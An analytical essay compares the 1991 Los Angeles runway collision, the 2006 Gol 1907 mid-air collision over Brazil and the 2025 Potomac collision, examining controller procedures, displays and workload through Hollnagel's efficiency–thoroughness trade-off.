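A tower's flight strips are slips of paper, one inch by six, in plastic holders. The FAA's account of the accident, *Boeing 737-300 and Fairchild Metroliner SA-227-AC*, explains that controllers stack them in the order they will hand off the aircraft. Controllers use the stack to remember which aircraft are waiting, and a gap in it suggests that something has gone wrong.

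Under the 1988 national standards, the clearance delivery controller, who issues route clearances before an aircraft moves, passed each strip to the ground controller. The ground controller checked the strip and marked on it the assigned runway and any unusual starting point. The strip then went to the local controller.

Under a local supplement dated 11 January 1990, strips at Los Angeles went from clearance delivery straight to the local controller, skipping ground control, which did not have to mark them. The supplement also listed every intersection as a designated departure point, so there seem to have been no unusual departure points to mark.

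The change was meant to reduce the ground controllers' workload. They no longer had to mark strips or arrange intersection take-offs with the local controller, because pilots could ask the local controller themselves. This saved some work but moved some to the local controller, who now had to find the right strip, work out where the aircraft was and remember it, while also keeping the runway clear.

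The full procedure might have helped in two ways. The first is that SkyWest's strip might have shown taxiway 45, though the crew would have had to tell the ground controller about the intersection, and in fact they first asked the local controller. The mark would have told the local controller where to look only if she reread the strip before USAir landed, and a controller who has forgotten an aircraft has little reason to reread its strip. Even then, it would have shown where SkyWest was going to start from, not that it was already on the runway.

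The second way is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the local controller's memory. A ground controller who needed a strip for Wings West 5072 would have noticed it was missing when the aircraft began to taxi, and could have found it before the local controller became busy. She would then have had strips for both Metroliners. Instead, she had SkyWest's strip and could see one Metroliner on the taxiway, so the two appeared to match.

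In the survey case where sorting strips kept tower controllers from watching the runway, managers gave the sorting to an assistant, but nobody at Los Angeles took over the ground controller's check.

The tower's managers denied departing from the national standards. The standards told staff to forward a strip to the "appropriate position", and the current and former managers testified that this could be the local controller. The NTSB replied that standardisation would be pointless if each tower could choose its own sequence. The former manager, who by then worked on tower procedures at FAA headquarters, conceded under questioning that he didn't believe a facility could deviate from the standards.

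FAA evaluators visited the tower in July 1989 and February 1990 and didn't report the missing step either time. The NTSB counts both visits as failures. The first took place almost six months before the supplement, so criticizing it is fair only if the tower was already omitting the step. The second took place a month after the supplement, and the evaluators spent 12 hours monitoring control positions.

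The arrangement had seemed to work for a long time. The tower handled about 632,000 take-offs, landings and other operations a year, so it probably handled more than 600,000 under the supplement before the collision.

### Traffic, radar and the view from the tower

The controller described her traffic as "light to moderate", and the NTSB called it moderate. Seven aircraft were on her frequency at impact. Yet the NTSB also wrote that her duties had become abnormally burdensome. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the number of aircraft is a poor measure of how much talking they require. In the last 3 minutes and 43 seconds, the frequency carried more than 60 transmissions, or about one every 3.7 seconds.

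The airport had a ground radar that showed aircraft and vehicles on the runways, but the display at her position was out of service. The system had been unreliable since at least 1980. Controllers had used it only in poor visibility until February 1986, when the FAA ordered them to run it every night. The maintenance manager said its worst problems began then. In December 1987 he proposed returning to using it only in poor visibility, to make the equipment last longer, but the tower manager refused. Four days before the collision, the maintenance manager was still asking for a replacement.

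This was also a trade-off, and here the tower manager chose the more thorough option, although the extra checking wore out the equipment needed to do it.

The NTSB concluded that a working radar display probably wouldn't have prevented the accident, since a controller who had forgotten SkyWest had no reason to look for it at taxiway 45. That is true of a controller who uses the radar to find aircraft she already has in mind. But under the tower's own order, local controllers were to use the radar, when applicable, to make sure that the runway was clear. A controller who checks the whole runway before every landing doesn't need to remember what is on it. The NTSB may still be right about that night, but it underestimated how much a routine check can help.

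Seeing the runway from the tower was harder than usual. SkyWest was about 3,900 feet away, in the dark, beyond bright lamps on the roof of Terminal 2. When investigators later put an identical Metroliner in the same place, observers in the tower agreed that glare from three of the lamps made that part of the runway difficult to see but didn't hide it completely.

The terminal's manager recalled that the tower had once phoned to complain about a different group of lamps, and that an electrician had turned them down. He said nobody had contacted the terminal about the northern lamps, which had been in use since about June 1989. If so, controllers had put up with the glare for about 20 months.

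The controller told investigators that she never saw the SkyWest plane and was watching the Wings West aircraft near the end of the runway, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Controller Says She Confused Similar Planes*.

The pilots were no better placed to notice the mistake. From behind and above, the Metroliner's tail light blended into the lights along the centre of the runway, and SkyWest's crews switched on their bright strobe lights only after receiving take-off clearance. USAir's first officer, who survived, testified that the aircraft "was invisible". Both crews were on the same frequency, so each could have heard the other's clearance for runway 24 left. But the NTSB cites NASA research suggesting that pilots under a controller's direction may leave some of the tracking of other traffic to the controller. Transmissions also came every few seconds, so each crew could easily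 have missed the other's clearance.

### Blaming the tower or the controller

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the tower managers' failure to provide redundancy comparable to the national standards, together with the FAA's failure to direct and oversee those managers. It said these failures created an environment that ultimately led the controller to lose track of her traffic. It listed the FAA's weak quality assurance as a contributing factor. All five board members signed the report, which contains no dissent.

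The NTSB had reasoned in the same way about a collision at Atlanta in January 1990, when a landing 727 struck a smaller aircraft that had landed just ahead of it. In *Runway Collision of Eastern Airlines Boeing 727, Flight 111* (1991), the NTSB blamed procedures that didn't allow for "occasional lapses in performance that must be expected".

Some evidence also counted against the controller herself. She had become fully qualified at Los Angeles only in December 1990, her first full qualification at a tower in the busiest class. Six weeks before the collision, a supervisor watched her work and recorded five deficiencies. They included losing awareness of the separation between aircraft and calling an aircraft by the wrong name, and she did both on the night of the accident. The supervisor discussed the deficiencies with her but arranged no further training. The training programme classed each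 of those two errors as a "critical training indicator", but he later testified that he wasn't completely clear what the term meant.

Other controllers had worked under the same strip procedure for a year without a collision like this one, so the procedure alone was not enough to cause it. But one accident is too few to show that she was more likely than her colleagues to have one. The stronger argument for concentrating on the tower is the practical one that a second person handling the strips would have given some protection against any controller forgetting an aircraft, while better training might have made this controller less likely to forget one.

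### A trade-off or a lapse of memory

The simplest explanation is that the controller forgot an aircraft, and the details fit this better than a shortcut. Leaving SkyWest on the runway saved her no time or effort, because it blocked the runway for the aircraft behind it. A controller in a hurry would have had good reason to give the take-off clearance, which takes a few seconds.

She was not generally careless about checking, either. Just before clearing USAir, she asked Southwest 725 whether it was holding short of the runway and waited for the answer. The exchange took about seven seconds on a crowded frequency. She seems to have been making sure the runway was free, but she checked only with the aircraft she remembered.

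The controller may have only glanced along the runway because she expected it to be empty, which would be an example of Hollnagel's "It looks fine" shortcut. But nobody recorded where she looked or for how long, and with the glare and the faint lights, she might have missed the SkyWest plane even if she had searched carefully.

A third possibility is that she never knew where SkyWest was. She testified that she didn't hear the words "at forty five" in its first call, and the NTSB couldn't determine whether she had. This would explain why she mistook the Metroliner at the end of the runway for SkyWest. It doesn't explain the landing clearance by itself. Wherever she thought SkyWest was, she had ordered it onto that runway, so she must also have lost track of the order.

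The efficiency–thoroughness trade-off describes what the managers did much better. They removed a check to save work, and the FAA says they assumed that safety wouldn't suffer. This is the organisational kind of shortcut in Hollnagel's account. The managers had written it into a procedure a year earlier, so investigators didn't have to infer it from the outcome. The controller left SkyWest on the runway because she forgot about it, and the managers' trade-off helps to explain why so little in the tower reminded her.

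Even so, the managers' decision wasn't obviously unreasonable when they made it, since ground controllers have to look away from the taxiways to mark strips. The managers' mistake was to consider only this drawback, without asking what else depended on the marking, such as noticing that a strip was missing.

### Rules on waiting on runways

From 16 February 1991, about two weeks after the collision, the FAA barred controllers from sending an aircraft to wait on a runway at an intersection between sunset and sunrise, or at any time if they couldn't see the intersection from the tower. The FAA later added the rule to its air traffic control handbook.

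The rule would have kept SkyWest off the runway at taxiway 45 until it could take off, even if the controller later forgot about it. The 1991 notice didn't forbid aircraft from waiting at the end of the runway after dark, where a controller could still forget them. At Los Angeles, the end of the runway is about 2,350 feet from the tower, closer than taxiway 45, and controllers would normally expect a departing aircraft to be there.

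NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1991), a letter sent to the FAA that December, contained 18 new recommendations. The NTSB wanted Los Angeles to use separate runways for arrivals and departures and to restore the redundancy in the national standards. It also asked for standard phrases that would require pilots and controllers to name the intersection instead of saying "we'd like to go from here". Meanwhile, an FAA group was planning to abolish the separate book of national standards and move parts of it into the handbook. The NTSB opposed this because it feared the requirements would be weakened.

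According to the FAA, its revised policy on flight strips set out what local procedures must cover when a facility doesn't use strips, rather than simply insisting on the old procedure. The policy also stated that "no misunderstanding will occur" as a result. That is the right aim, but local managers still have to work out how to achieve it, and the managers at Los Angeles had also believed their arrangement was safe.

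To reduce glare, the tower asked in writing for changes to the Terminal 2 lamps. *Most Lights Near LAX Tower Readjusted After Accident* (Smith, 1991) reported that most of the lights near the tower had been readjusted by May. In November, the FAA and the city began a joint safety study that would cover the airport's layout, equipment and control procedures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study on Improving Safety at LAX Due This Week*. Newer ground radar labels each aircraft on the display, so a controller can tell one Metroliner from another without relying on a strip.

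The FAA describes these measures but gives no figures for similar conflicts before and after them, so it is uncertain how much they reduced the risk. A few years without another such collision at Los Angeles would prove little, since the old arrangement had also seemed safe for a year. Counts of the times controllers forgot an aircraft on a runway but remembered it in time would be more informative, if controllers reported those cases.

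## The 2006 collision over Brazil

On 29 September 2006, Gol flight 1907, a Boeing 737 flying from Manaus to Brasília, collided almost head-on with an Embraer Legacy business jet at flight level 370 above the Amazon forest. Their left wings struck each other. The 737 lost about a third of its wing and broke up in a spiral dive, killing all 154 people aboard. The Legacy stayed controllable, and its crew landed at a military airfield with all seven occupants unhurt. Unlike the Los Angeles controller, who had forgotten an aircraft, the controllers in Brazil remembered both, but for an hour they believed the Legacy was 1,000 feet lower than it was.

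The main account of the accident is the *Final Report* (2008) by CENIPA, the Brazilian Air Force's accident investigation centre. The Air Force also runs the country's air traffic control. Most of the controllers and supervisors involved at the Brasília centre refused interviews, so CENIPA had to infer their reasoning from written statements, recordings and radar replays.

ExcelAire, an American charter company, had just taken delivery of the new Legacy, and two of the company's pilots were flying it from the factory at São José dos Campos to Manaus, on the way to Florida. The flight plan called for cruising level 370 as far as Brasília, 360 from there to a navigation point called TERES, and 380 for the rest of the way. At Brasília the route turned left onto an airway that carried traffic in both directions. Aircraft heading for Manaus normally used even levels there, such as 360 and 380,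 and oncoming aircraft used odd ones, such as 350 and 370. The descent to 360 at Brasília was therefore meant to keep the Legacy clear of oncoming traffic. Gol 1907 had planned to fly at 410, but its crew asked for 370 and a controller arranged it.

CENIPA's times are in Universal Time, three hours ahead of Brasília.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:41:57 | A ground controller gives the Legacy's crew a clearance to Manaus at level 370. |
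| 18:51 | The crew report level 370 to a new controller at Brasília. This is their last two-way contact with the centre. |
| About 18:54 | The Legacy's data block changes from "370=370" to "370=360". |
| 18:55:48 | The Legacy passes Brasília, still at 370. |
| 19:02:08 | Its transponder signal stops. The data block reads "370Z360". |
| 19:18:38 | A relieving controller takes over, having heard that the Legacy is at 360. |
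| 19:26:51 | He makes the first of seven calls to the Legacy. |
| 19:48:16 | The Legacy's crew start calling the centre. |
| 19:53:30 | An assistant controller tells the next centre that the Legacy is at 360. |
| 19:56:54 | The aircraft collide. |

### A clearance with one altitude

Before departure, the ground controller at São José dos Campos telephoned the Brasília centre for the Legacy's clearance. An assistant controller there gave him level 370, a transponder code and the first point on the route. The ground controller passed these on to the crew, with the departure procedure, as a clearance to Manaus. Brazilian rules required the clearance to include the later levels, or at least the point up to which level 370 applied.

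The transcript in CENIPA's report shows that Brasília gave the ground controller only the first of the three levels, 370. The assistant at Brasília who left out the other two had qualified for the position less than four weeks earlier. The transcript contradicts Lacagnina (2009), who writes in *Midair over the Amazon* that Brasília gave the ground controller all three levels and that he relayed only the first.

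The ground controller knew that the rules called for a clearance covering the whole route. He assumed that Brasília still needed agreement from its other sectors and from Manaus, and that the remaining levels would therefore come later. His colleagues thought the same way. One told CENIPA that a complete clearance would delay the departure and might be useless, since so much changes during a flight. The head of the unit's operations section saw nothing abnormal in the clearance and said that everybody worked that way.

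The assumption usually held because controllers along the route do order level changes when they are due. A full check would have taken only one question to Brasília, but the staff at São José believed that they could not add anything to a clearance from the centre, and one of them said that only the pilot could question it. The pilots were poorly placed to do so because they had received the flight plan in the cockpit shortly before departure and had paid more attention to the route than to the levels. They took the clearance to mean flight level 370 all the way to Manaus.

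The American investigators doubted that the short clearance mattered much. The NTSB's *U.S. Detailed Comments on Draft Final Report of Aircraft Accident* points out that any later instruction would have replaced it, although a complete clearance might have served as a reminder to the crew. The short clearance did not itself put the Legacy at a wrong level, since 370 was correct as far as Brasília and controllers had more than an hour to add the rest. But it made the pilots less useful as a safeguard, because they weren't expecting a descent at Brasília and so had no reason to notice that nobody had ordered one.

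### The descent that nobody ordered

The Legacy approached Brasília through sector 5. At 18:50, about 12 minutes before the aircraft would reach the boundary with sector 7, the sector 5 controller told the crew to change to the next controller's frequency. The aircraft was due to descend at Brasília, which was still ahead of it and well inside sector 5.

Controllers could transfer an aircraft early if both agreed, but the one handing it over still had to pass on anything unfinished. In his written statement, the sector 5 controller mentioned only telling his colleague which frequency he had assigned. Their consoles were close together, so they probably spoke directly, and no recording of the exchange exists.

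The sector 5 controller could leave the descent to his sector 7 colleague, who would be talking to the crew by the time it was due. The sector 7 controller could assume that sector 5 had already dealt with the descent, because it belonged to sector 5's airspace, and the NTSB considers this assumption understandable. Controllers may tell a crew in advance to stay at level 370 until Brasília and then descend to 360, and the NTSB thinks sector 5 should ideally have done so. A crew with that instruction would have reported level 370 on first contact, as the Legacy's crew did, so the report was consistent with the sector 7 controller's assumption.

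The crew might still have caught the omission. Pilots usually asked for a planned level change when it was due, and controllers queried those who didn't. But the Legacy's pilots were waiting for instructions. The new controller had told them they were under radar surveillance, which meant they did not have to report passing points on the route, and they could not change level without his permission. The controllers and the pilots were thus relying on each other to raise the level change, and neither did.

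A full check would have meant briefly asking sector 5 or the crew which level the aircraft was cleared for after Brasília.

### How the screen came to show 360

The Legacy's data block showed two altitudes. The left-hand figure was the aircraft's actual level, as reported by its transponder. The right-hand figure was the level a controller had authorised. Controllers typed in the authorised level when they issued a new clearance, but about two minutes before a planned level change, the software replaced it with the level in the flight plan. This is why "370=370" became "370=360" without a controller typing anything.

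The new figure looked exactly like an authorised level. "370=360" could mean either that a descent was due and a controller still had to order it, or that a controller had already ordered it and the aircraft had not yet started down. According to CENIPA, the controllers' manual did not explain these two meanings, although a training course covered them.

The ambiguity usually did no harm. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations, whose representatives visited the centre soon after the accident, explains in FlightGlobal's *Automated procedures may have contributed to accident* that controllers would normally notice the mismatch and order the descent. The computer was in effect giving them a reminder, but they could mistake it for a record of something already done.

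The sector 7 controller wrote that he had gone through all the flight plans and seen that the Legacy's plan showed 360 after Brasília, as did its data block. Everything seemed calm, so he turned back to other traffic. But the computer had copied the 360 in the data block from the flight plan, so the two figures he compared would have matched whatever the aircraft was doing.

The controller needed the figure on the left, which showed the altitude reported by the Legacy's transponder. For more than six minutes after the aircraft passed Brasília, the transponder continued to report 370. A descent of 1,000 feet takes a minute or two, so a second look after a few minutes should have raised a doubt, even if he believed that the crew had been told to descend.

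The NTSB argues that typing in a new level also helps controllers confirm that they have issued the right altitude and that the pilot has read it back correctly. The automatic change saved a few keystrokes but removed this check.

Much of the controller's attention was on an air force aircraft climbing through his airspace while an airliner descended in the same area. He was unsure of the air force aircraft's route and asked a colleague to confirm it with the air defence unit. He was checking one possible problem thoroughly at about the time he missed another, and his screen did not show which was more dangerous.

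### When the transponder stopped

At 19:02:08 the centre stopped receiving the Legacy's transponder signal. The circle around the aircraft's position symbol disappeared, and the "=" in its data block became a "Z". The figure to the left of the "Z" was now a height estimate from military radar, and controllers were not allowed to use it to keep civil aircraft apart. The estimate was unreliable. *Normal people in normal organizations* (Carvalho and Gomes, 2008) reports that it put the Legacy at 33,400 feet at 19:07:48 and at 37,200 feet ten seconds later, while the aircraft's own recorder showed a steady 37,000 feet.

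The rules required the controller to tell the crew that he had lost their signal. They also required 2,000 feet of vertical separation between other traffic and an aircraft without a working transponder, rather than the 1,000 feet allowed between properly equipped aircraft in that airspace.

The sector 7 controller did neither. Carvalho and Gomes say that he noticed the loss but was satisfied with the remaining radar information and assumed that the Legacy was following its plan. CENIPA is less certain and considers it possible that he never noticed the loss or didn't know what the symbols meant. Either way, his assumption was reasonable for most flights, since aircraft generally fly at their planned levels once controllers have authorised them. Some of the changing height estimates also seemed to show a descent, which may have contributed to his assumption.

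The controller could have checked the Legacy's altitude with one radio call. The crew would have answered that they were at flight level 370, and he could have asked them to check their transponder. He could also have corrected their frequency, since sector 5 had assigned them one that belonged to sector 9. A test flight after the accident lost contact on that frequency about 100 nautical miles beyond Brasília. At the Legacy's speed, a call should have worked for roughly eight minutes after the transponder stopped.

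The pilots could have noticed the loss themselves. Their displays showed "TCAS OFF" in white letters and "STANDBY" in green, but no alarm sounded. Both pilots were busy using a laptop to work out whether they could land and take off safely at Manaus, where part of the runway was closed. CENIPA says they should have finished these calculations on the ground, and blames a hurried departure. The pilots had also taken a shortcut by putting off a task that seemed able to wait, and it then competed with watching the instruments.

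Nobody knows exactly how the transponder went into standby. Tests found no fault in the equipment, and a pilot would have had to press a button twice within 20 seconds to put it in standby. Lacagnina summarises the Brazilian view that one of the pilots most likely did this by accident while using other functions of the same control unit. The NTSB also thinks it was an accident but suggests that a pilot's foot may have touched the unit. Its observers found that a pilot could comfortably rest a foot on top of the footrest guard, close enough to touch it. CENIPA's ergonomic study had ruled out foot contact, but only for a pilot using the footrest normally.

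With the transponder off, the collision avoidance systems on the two aircraft could not detect each other, so neither crew received a warning.

### A handover based on the flight plan

At about 19:18 the sector 7 controller handed his position to a colleague and told him that the Legacy was at flight level 360. The briefing did not follow the centre's checklist. The centre's rules required a controller leaving a position to identify any aircraft that had no radio contact or no working transponder. The relieving controller would normally assume that a colleague who had been watching the traffic knew where it was. The Finnish survey found that incomplete briefings are common. They seldom have consequences within the hour.

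Accounts differ on whether the relieving controller questioned this information. Carvalho and Gomes say he did not. According to CENIPA, he wrote that he did, because the electronic strip showed 360 at Brasília and 380 at TERES, and that his colleague answered that the aircraft was maintaining 360. CENIPA's version is more detailed and includes a plausible reason for the question, but it relies on the controller's own statement after a fatal accident, and nobody recorded the handover.

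If the statement is true, the question did not help because the person answering knew no more than the strip showed. The relieving controller then noticed that the transponder signal was missing and wondered whether the Legacy was at 360 or 380. Both levels came from the flight plan, and he seems never to have considered 370. The data block now read "385Z360", so the radar estimate did not support 360 either. A full check would have meant asking the crew.

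A supervisor might have caught the mistake, but the supervisors had changed over at about 19:15. The new supervisor was also covering for a team chief and a team supervisor who were away from the control room. CENIPA found no sign that either controller asked him for help.

### The late radio calls

The relieving controller's doubts led him to call the Legacy at 19:26:51, about eight minutes after he took over. He made six calls by 19:34, transmitting on six frequencies at once. The crew were using only one of these frequencies, and the aircraft was already out of range on it. He then made no calls for 19 minutes. During his shift he changed the Legacy's strip from 380 to 360 at TERES, which made the official record match what his colleague had told him.

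The controller knew that he had no transponder signal from the aircraft and no answer on the radio, and from 19:38 it was also missing from his radar. The rules no longer left him a choice, and he should have followed the procedures for lost communication, told a supervisor and warned the next centre. He could also have asked another crew to pass on a message, as a cargo crew did for the damaged Legacy after the collision. The emergency frequency would not have helped, because it was not working in that area.

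The Legacy's copilot, alone in the cockpit, realised at 19:48 that nobody had called for a long time. He made 12 calls in under five minutes. The centre's equipment recorded some of them, but on frequencies that the controller had not selected at his console. At 19:53:39 the controller called for the seventh time and got through, telling the crew to contact the Amazon centre at Manaus. The copilot missed some digits of the new frequency and asked for them again, but the controller did not hear him. The crew called seven more times before the collision.

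Nine seconds before that seventh call, an assistant controller had telephoned the Amazon centre to transfer the Legacy. He gave its level as 360, which he took from the strip, and mentioned none of the problems. The Amazon controller replied that he had the aircraft. He may have meant a faint radar mark on his screen, or only the electronic strip. He assumed the transponder signal was missing because one of his own radars was out of service, although it was already working again. When the crew didn't call him, he attributed this to the region's usual radio problems. Each explanation was reasonable by itself. He was expected to catch an error passed on from Brasília, but he had less than three and a half minutes.

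In the same few minutes, the Amazon centre told Brasília that Gol 1907 was coming the other way at flight level 370. Controllers at both centres now had figures showing the two aircraft 1,000 feet apart, half the vertical separation required when one aircraft has no working transponder.

The controllers could have prevented the collision without knowing the Legacy's true level, by applying the 2,000-foot rule to the level they believed it was at. The rule provides a larger margin because altitude information may be wrong. The NTSB says that Brasília could have asked the Amazon centre to move the 737. At flight level 380, the 737 would have been 2,000 feet above the Legacy's supposed level and 1,000 feet above its real one.

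### How busy the controllers were

When the Legacy passed Brasília, the sector 7 controller was handling five other aircraft. He was also covering sectors 8 and 9, because traffic was light enough for the centre to combine them. CENIPA ruled out excessive workload. The centre's limit for combined sectors was 12 aircraft, but a controller was supposed to have an assistant when handling six or more, and he was handling six alone.

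The sector 5 controller was busier, with nine aircraft according to the radar replay. A safety official at the centre, who put the number at 12, thought the controller probably handed the Legacy over early to reduce his load. If the official was right, the early handover fits Hollnagel's argument well, because a controller under some pressure saved effort by giving an aircraft, along with an unfinished task, to a quieter colleague.

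The Amazon controller had about nine aircraft and no assistant, although his centre's rules required him to ask for one when he reached eight. But the mistake had occurred nearly an hour earlier.

Demand explains the sector 7 controller's part less well. He was handling six aircraft, which left him time for a ten-second call, and he had already taken time to check the military aircraft's route. Controllers can evidently take dangerous shortcuts even when demand is not high. His remark that everything was calm suggests that he stopped checking because he was confident, not because he was short of time.

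The organisation was under more pressure than the individual controller. The former head of the Brasília centre told CENIPA that the centre's biggest problem was a staff shortage, which made it hard to release people for training. Combining sectors is a sensible way to use few controllers in quiet periods, but it also left one person choosing among the frequencies of three sectors, not all of which were available on his console.

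### Carvalho's analysis

The Brazilian researchers Paulo Carvalho and Jose Gomes analysed the accident with Hollnagel's functional resonance method, which examines how several ordinary variations can combine to produce an unusual outcome. They divided the system into functions, such as preparing the flight plan, issuing clearances, monitoring flights and detecting possible collisions.

The manufacturer normally prepared the flight plan for a new jet, so the pilots had little reason to study the Brazilian airways and depended on the clearance for their flight levels. But clearances were normally short, so the pilots depended on controllers along the route. They also expected the plan and the clearance to differ, and one of them explained that the clearance is the actual flight plan.

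Carvalho and Gomes found that nobody mentioned the planned level changes in any conversation between the pilots, the tower and the Brasília centre. They attribute the incomplete clearance to the efficiency–thoroughness rule "someone will communicate this later on". The ground controller's account of his own reasoning to investigators matches this rule, so in this case the rule doesn't rest only on the analysts' later interpretation.

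The rule fits everything up to Brasília. After that, the controllers assumed the opposite, that someone had already communicated the change. The relieving controller, the assistant and the Amazon controller all treated flight level 360 as settled. No one at any stage saw ordering the descent as their own immediate task.

de Carvalho (2011), in *The use of Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) in a mid-air collision*, develops the analysis further. Limits on equipment, training, time and supervision made people's work vary, and the system could not control the flight by either feedback or feedforward. Feedback would have meant noticing that the Legacy was at the wrong level and correcting it. Feedforward would have meant ordering the descent before the aircraft reached Brasília.

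De Carvalho concludes that control was lost under normal variability, without any catastrophic failure. This is convincing for the short clearance, which several people described as routine, but less so for the later steps. Even if no component broke, an hour without a transponder signal is not an ordinary variation, and neither is going 19 minutes without calling an aircraft that has stopped answering. To show that these were normal too, researchers would have to examine what controllers at the centre did on other shifts when they lost a signal.

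### The Brazilian and American disagreement

The Brazilian and American investigators largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about which ones explained the accident. According to the NTSB's *U.S. Summary Comments on the Draft Final Report of the Aircraft Accident*, the American team had no substantial disagreement with the facts.

CENIPA concentrated on what people did, though it also examined how staffing, training and supervision influenced the controllers. It listed procedures that controllers at São José, Brasília and Manaus had not followed, and attributed many of the lapses to low situational awareness, poor judgement and complacency. It also faulted the pilots for planning the flight badly and for not noticing that the transponder had stopped transmitting or that they had gone a long time without radio contact.

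The NTSB proposed that the accident happened because both crews followed clearances that put them at the same altitude in opposite directions. It blamed a combination of individual and institutional failures in air traffic control, and treated the inactive transponder as a contributing factor. Its sharpest criticism of the Brazilian draft concerned the displays, which showed requested and authorised altitudes in the same way. The NTSB called this a latent error, meaning a flaw built in long before the accident. It wanted the two altitudes to look different, for example through colour or blinking, and the military height estimate to appear only when a controller asked for it.

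The Americans found that the controllers had failed to respond properly to the loss of the transponder signal and radio contact. They also thought the Legacy's pilots should have questioned an unusual flight level during the hour they flew at it, although the pilots had broken no regulation. But they saw too little evidence to conclude that poor flight planning had contributed.

Both sides had interests to protect. Lacagnina reports that the controllers' federation accused CENIPA of putting the main responsibility on front-line staff because it was reluctant to expose its own organisation. The American team was defending the interests of the country where the Legacy was registered, and its advisers included representatives of ExcelAire and the avionics manufacturer.

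The American argument about the automatic altitude change is stronger. The feature would have made a descent that nobody had ordered look like an ordered one to any controller at that console. CENIPA described the feature at length, but the federation complained that the report made no recommendation about it. Complacency is a weaker explanation, because CENIPA inferred it mainly from the controllers' failure to act and could not question them about their reasons.

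CENIPA's emphasis on procedures is more convincing for the period after the transponder stopped. The relieving controller knew that the signal was missing and that nobody was answering, so a clearer display would have added little to what he knew. CENIPA recommended a more effective warning of lost altitude data, and training to ensure that controllers follow the procedures for lost signals and handovers. The training might have helped the relieving controller, who already had doubts, but it would probably have done less for the man he relieved, who thought he had checked the Legacy's level and found it correct.

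## The 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying as American Airlines flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River in Washington, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three soldiers in the helicopter died. Unlike the controllers in Brazil, who had relied on an altitude that nobody had confirmed with the crew, the Washington controller spoke to the helicopter's crew about the jet twice. Both times the crew answered that they had it in sight, but they were probably looking at a different aircraft.

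The controller had approved visual separation, which left the helicopter's crew to keep clear of the jet by eye. According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), visual separation had gradually become the normal way to keep helicopters and airliners apart at the airport.

### Why controllers approved visual separation early

Helicopters crossed the area on charted routes. One of these, Route 4, followed the east bank of the Potomac, opposite the airport, at a maximum of 200 feet, and passed beneath the final approach to runway 33. A jet on the normal descent path crossed the east bank about 75 feet above a helicopter at that limit, and the gap was smaller if the helicopter flew farther out over the water. Radar separation would have required 1.5 miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically, so a helicopter could pass in front of or under a landing jet only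 if someone was keeping the two apart by sight.

The alternative was to make the helicopter wait north or south of the approach path until the jet had landed. One Army instructor had flown Route 4 about 200 times and met traffic for runway 33 on fewer than ten of those flights. The tower had told him to hold each time he met such traffic. But no written procedure required this, and controllers used their own judgement.

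Holding a helicopter takes at least two radio exchanges, one to stop it and one to release it, and the controller has to remember it in between. On the night of the accident, pointing out the jet and approving visual separation took about eight seconds. Visual separation has no minimum distance, so the controller doesn't have to measure the gap either. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Katherine Wilson (2026) explained that visual separation reduced controllers' workload and congestion in the airspace. Controllers therefore had a motive to approve it as early as possible, because doing so while the two aircraft were still minutes apart let them turn to other work.

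A former operations manager said the tower relied on pilots to provide visual separation "99% of the time". Controllers could also provide it themselves by watching both aircraft, but he thought most were uncomfortable doing so because a helicopter's position is hard to judge from the tower, especially at night.

Approving visual separation early makes it harder for a pilot flying low over a city to find the right aircraft, because a distant jet at night is one light among several. Pilots also had reasons to accept quickly. Another Army instructor, who had long experience of the routes, admitted that he had sometimes requested visual separation before seeing the traffic, because otherwise he might have to hold. He knew roughly where the other aircraft was, expected to see it 15 to 20 seconds later, and assumed that other pilots did the same.

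In November 2024, FAA auditors at the tower noted a few cases in which a controller told an arriving crew that a helicopter had them in sight before the helicopter's crew had reported seeing them. The controllers were relying on the pilots to make this check, and at least one experienced pilot put it off until later.

### The pressure to keep aircraft moving

In good weather, with aircraft landing towards the north, the airport accepted 36 arrivals an hour. Over the years airlines had switched to larger aircraft, many of which needed the longest runway, runway 1, so arrivals and departures competed for it. Controllers made room for departures by asking one in every few arriving crews to leave the approach to runway 1 and circle to runway 33. Slowing an arrival instead would have delayed all the aircraft behind it.

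In 2023 the approach facility that sends aircraft to the tower asked to lower the limit on arrivals to 32 an hour. The tower's operations manager said district management called the request "too political". He also said a "make it work" attitude had become normal among the controllers.

On the night of the accident, the tower had asked for four miles between arrivals. In the half-hour before the collision, nine of the 16 gaps were shorter than that, including the one in front of flight 5342. Aircraft were waiting to depart, so the controller asked the flight's crew to take runway 33. The captain told his first officer that he didn't really want to, but they had the landing data for that runway and accepted. The controller's request solved a spacing problem on one runway but put the jet on a path that crossed the helicopter's.

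### The last minutes

The local controller was also doing the helicopter controller's job. Under the tower's procedures, the two positions should normally have been separate until 9:30 p.m. on weekdays, but supervisors could combine them at their discretion. That day the positions had been separate for only about 80 minutes. Enough controllers were on duty to staff both, but the supervisor considered it standard to combine them and saw no need to change that. Since June 2024, supervisors had no longer been required to record their reasons for combining the positions, so managers had lost a simple way to see how often it happened.

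Helicopters and airliners used different radio frequencies even when one controller was handling both. All the pilots could hear the controller, but helicopter and airliner crews couldn't hear each other. This reduced congestion on each frequency, but it also meant that two pilots could call the controller at once without knowing it.

The helicopter was on a training flight. The pilot was flying it with night-vision goggles, while an instructor handled the radio.

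| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:43:06 | The jet's crew call the tower, and the controller asks if they can use runway 33. |
| 8:43:39 | He clears the jet to circle to runway 33 and land. |
| 8:46:02 | He tells the helicopter's crew about the jet, 6.5 nautical miles away. The instructor reports it in sight and requests visual separation, which the controller approves. |
| About 8:46:30 | The controller now has 12 aircraft, five of them helicopters. |
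| 8:47:33 | The conflict alert starts. |
| 8:47:39 | He asks the helicopter's crew if they have the jet in sight. |
| 8:47:42 | He tells them to pass behind it, but they don't hear the whole instruction. |
| 8:47:44 | The instructor reports an aircraft in sight and requests visual separation again. The controller approves it. |
| 8:47:53 | The instructor tells his pilot to move left. |
| 8:47:59 | The aircraft collide at about 278 feet. |

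When the controller first mentioned the jet, it was one of five aircraft approaching from the south in the dark. From the helicopter, they would have looked like a tight cluster of lights near the horizon. The brightest light can seem the closest through night-vision goggles, even when it isn't. Static also blocked the word "circling", so the helicopter's crew heard only that the jet was "for runway 33". The full message might have helped the instructor anticipate that the jet would leave the line of lights and approach from his left.

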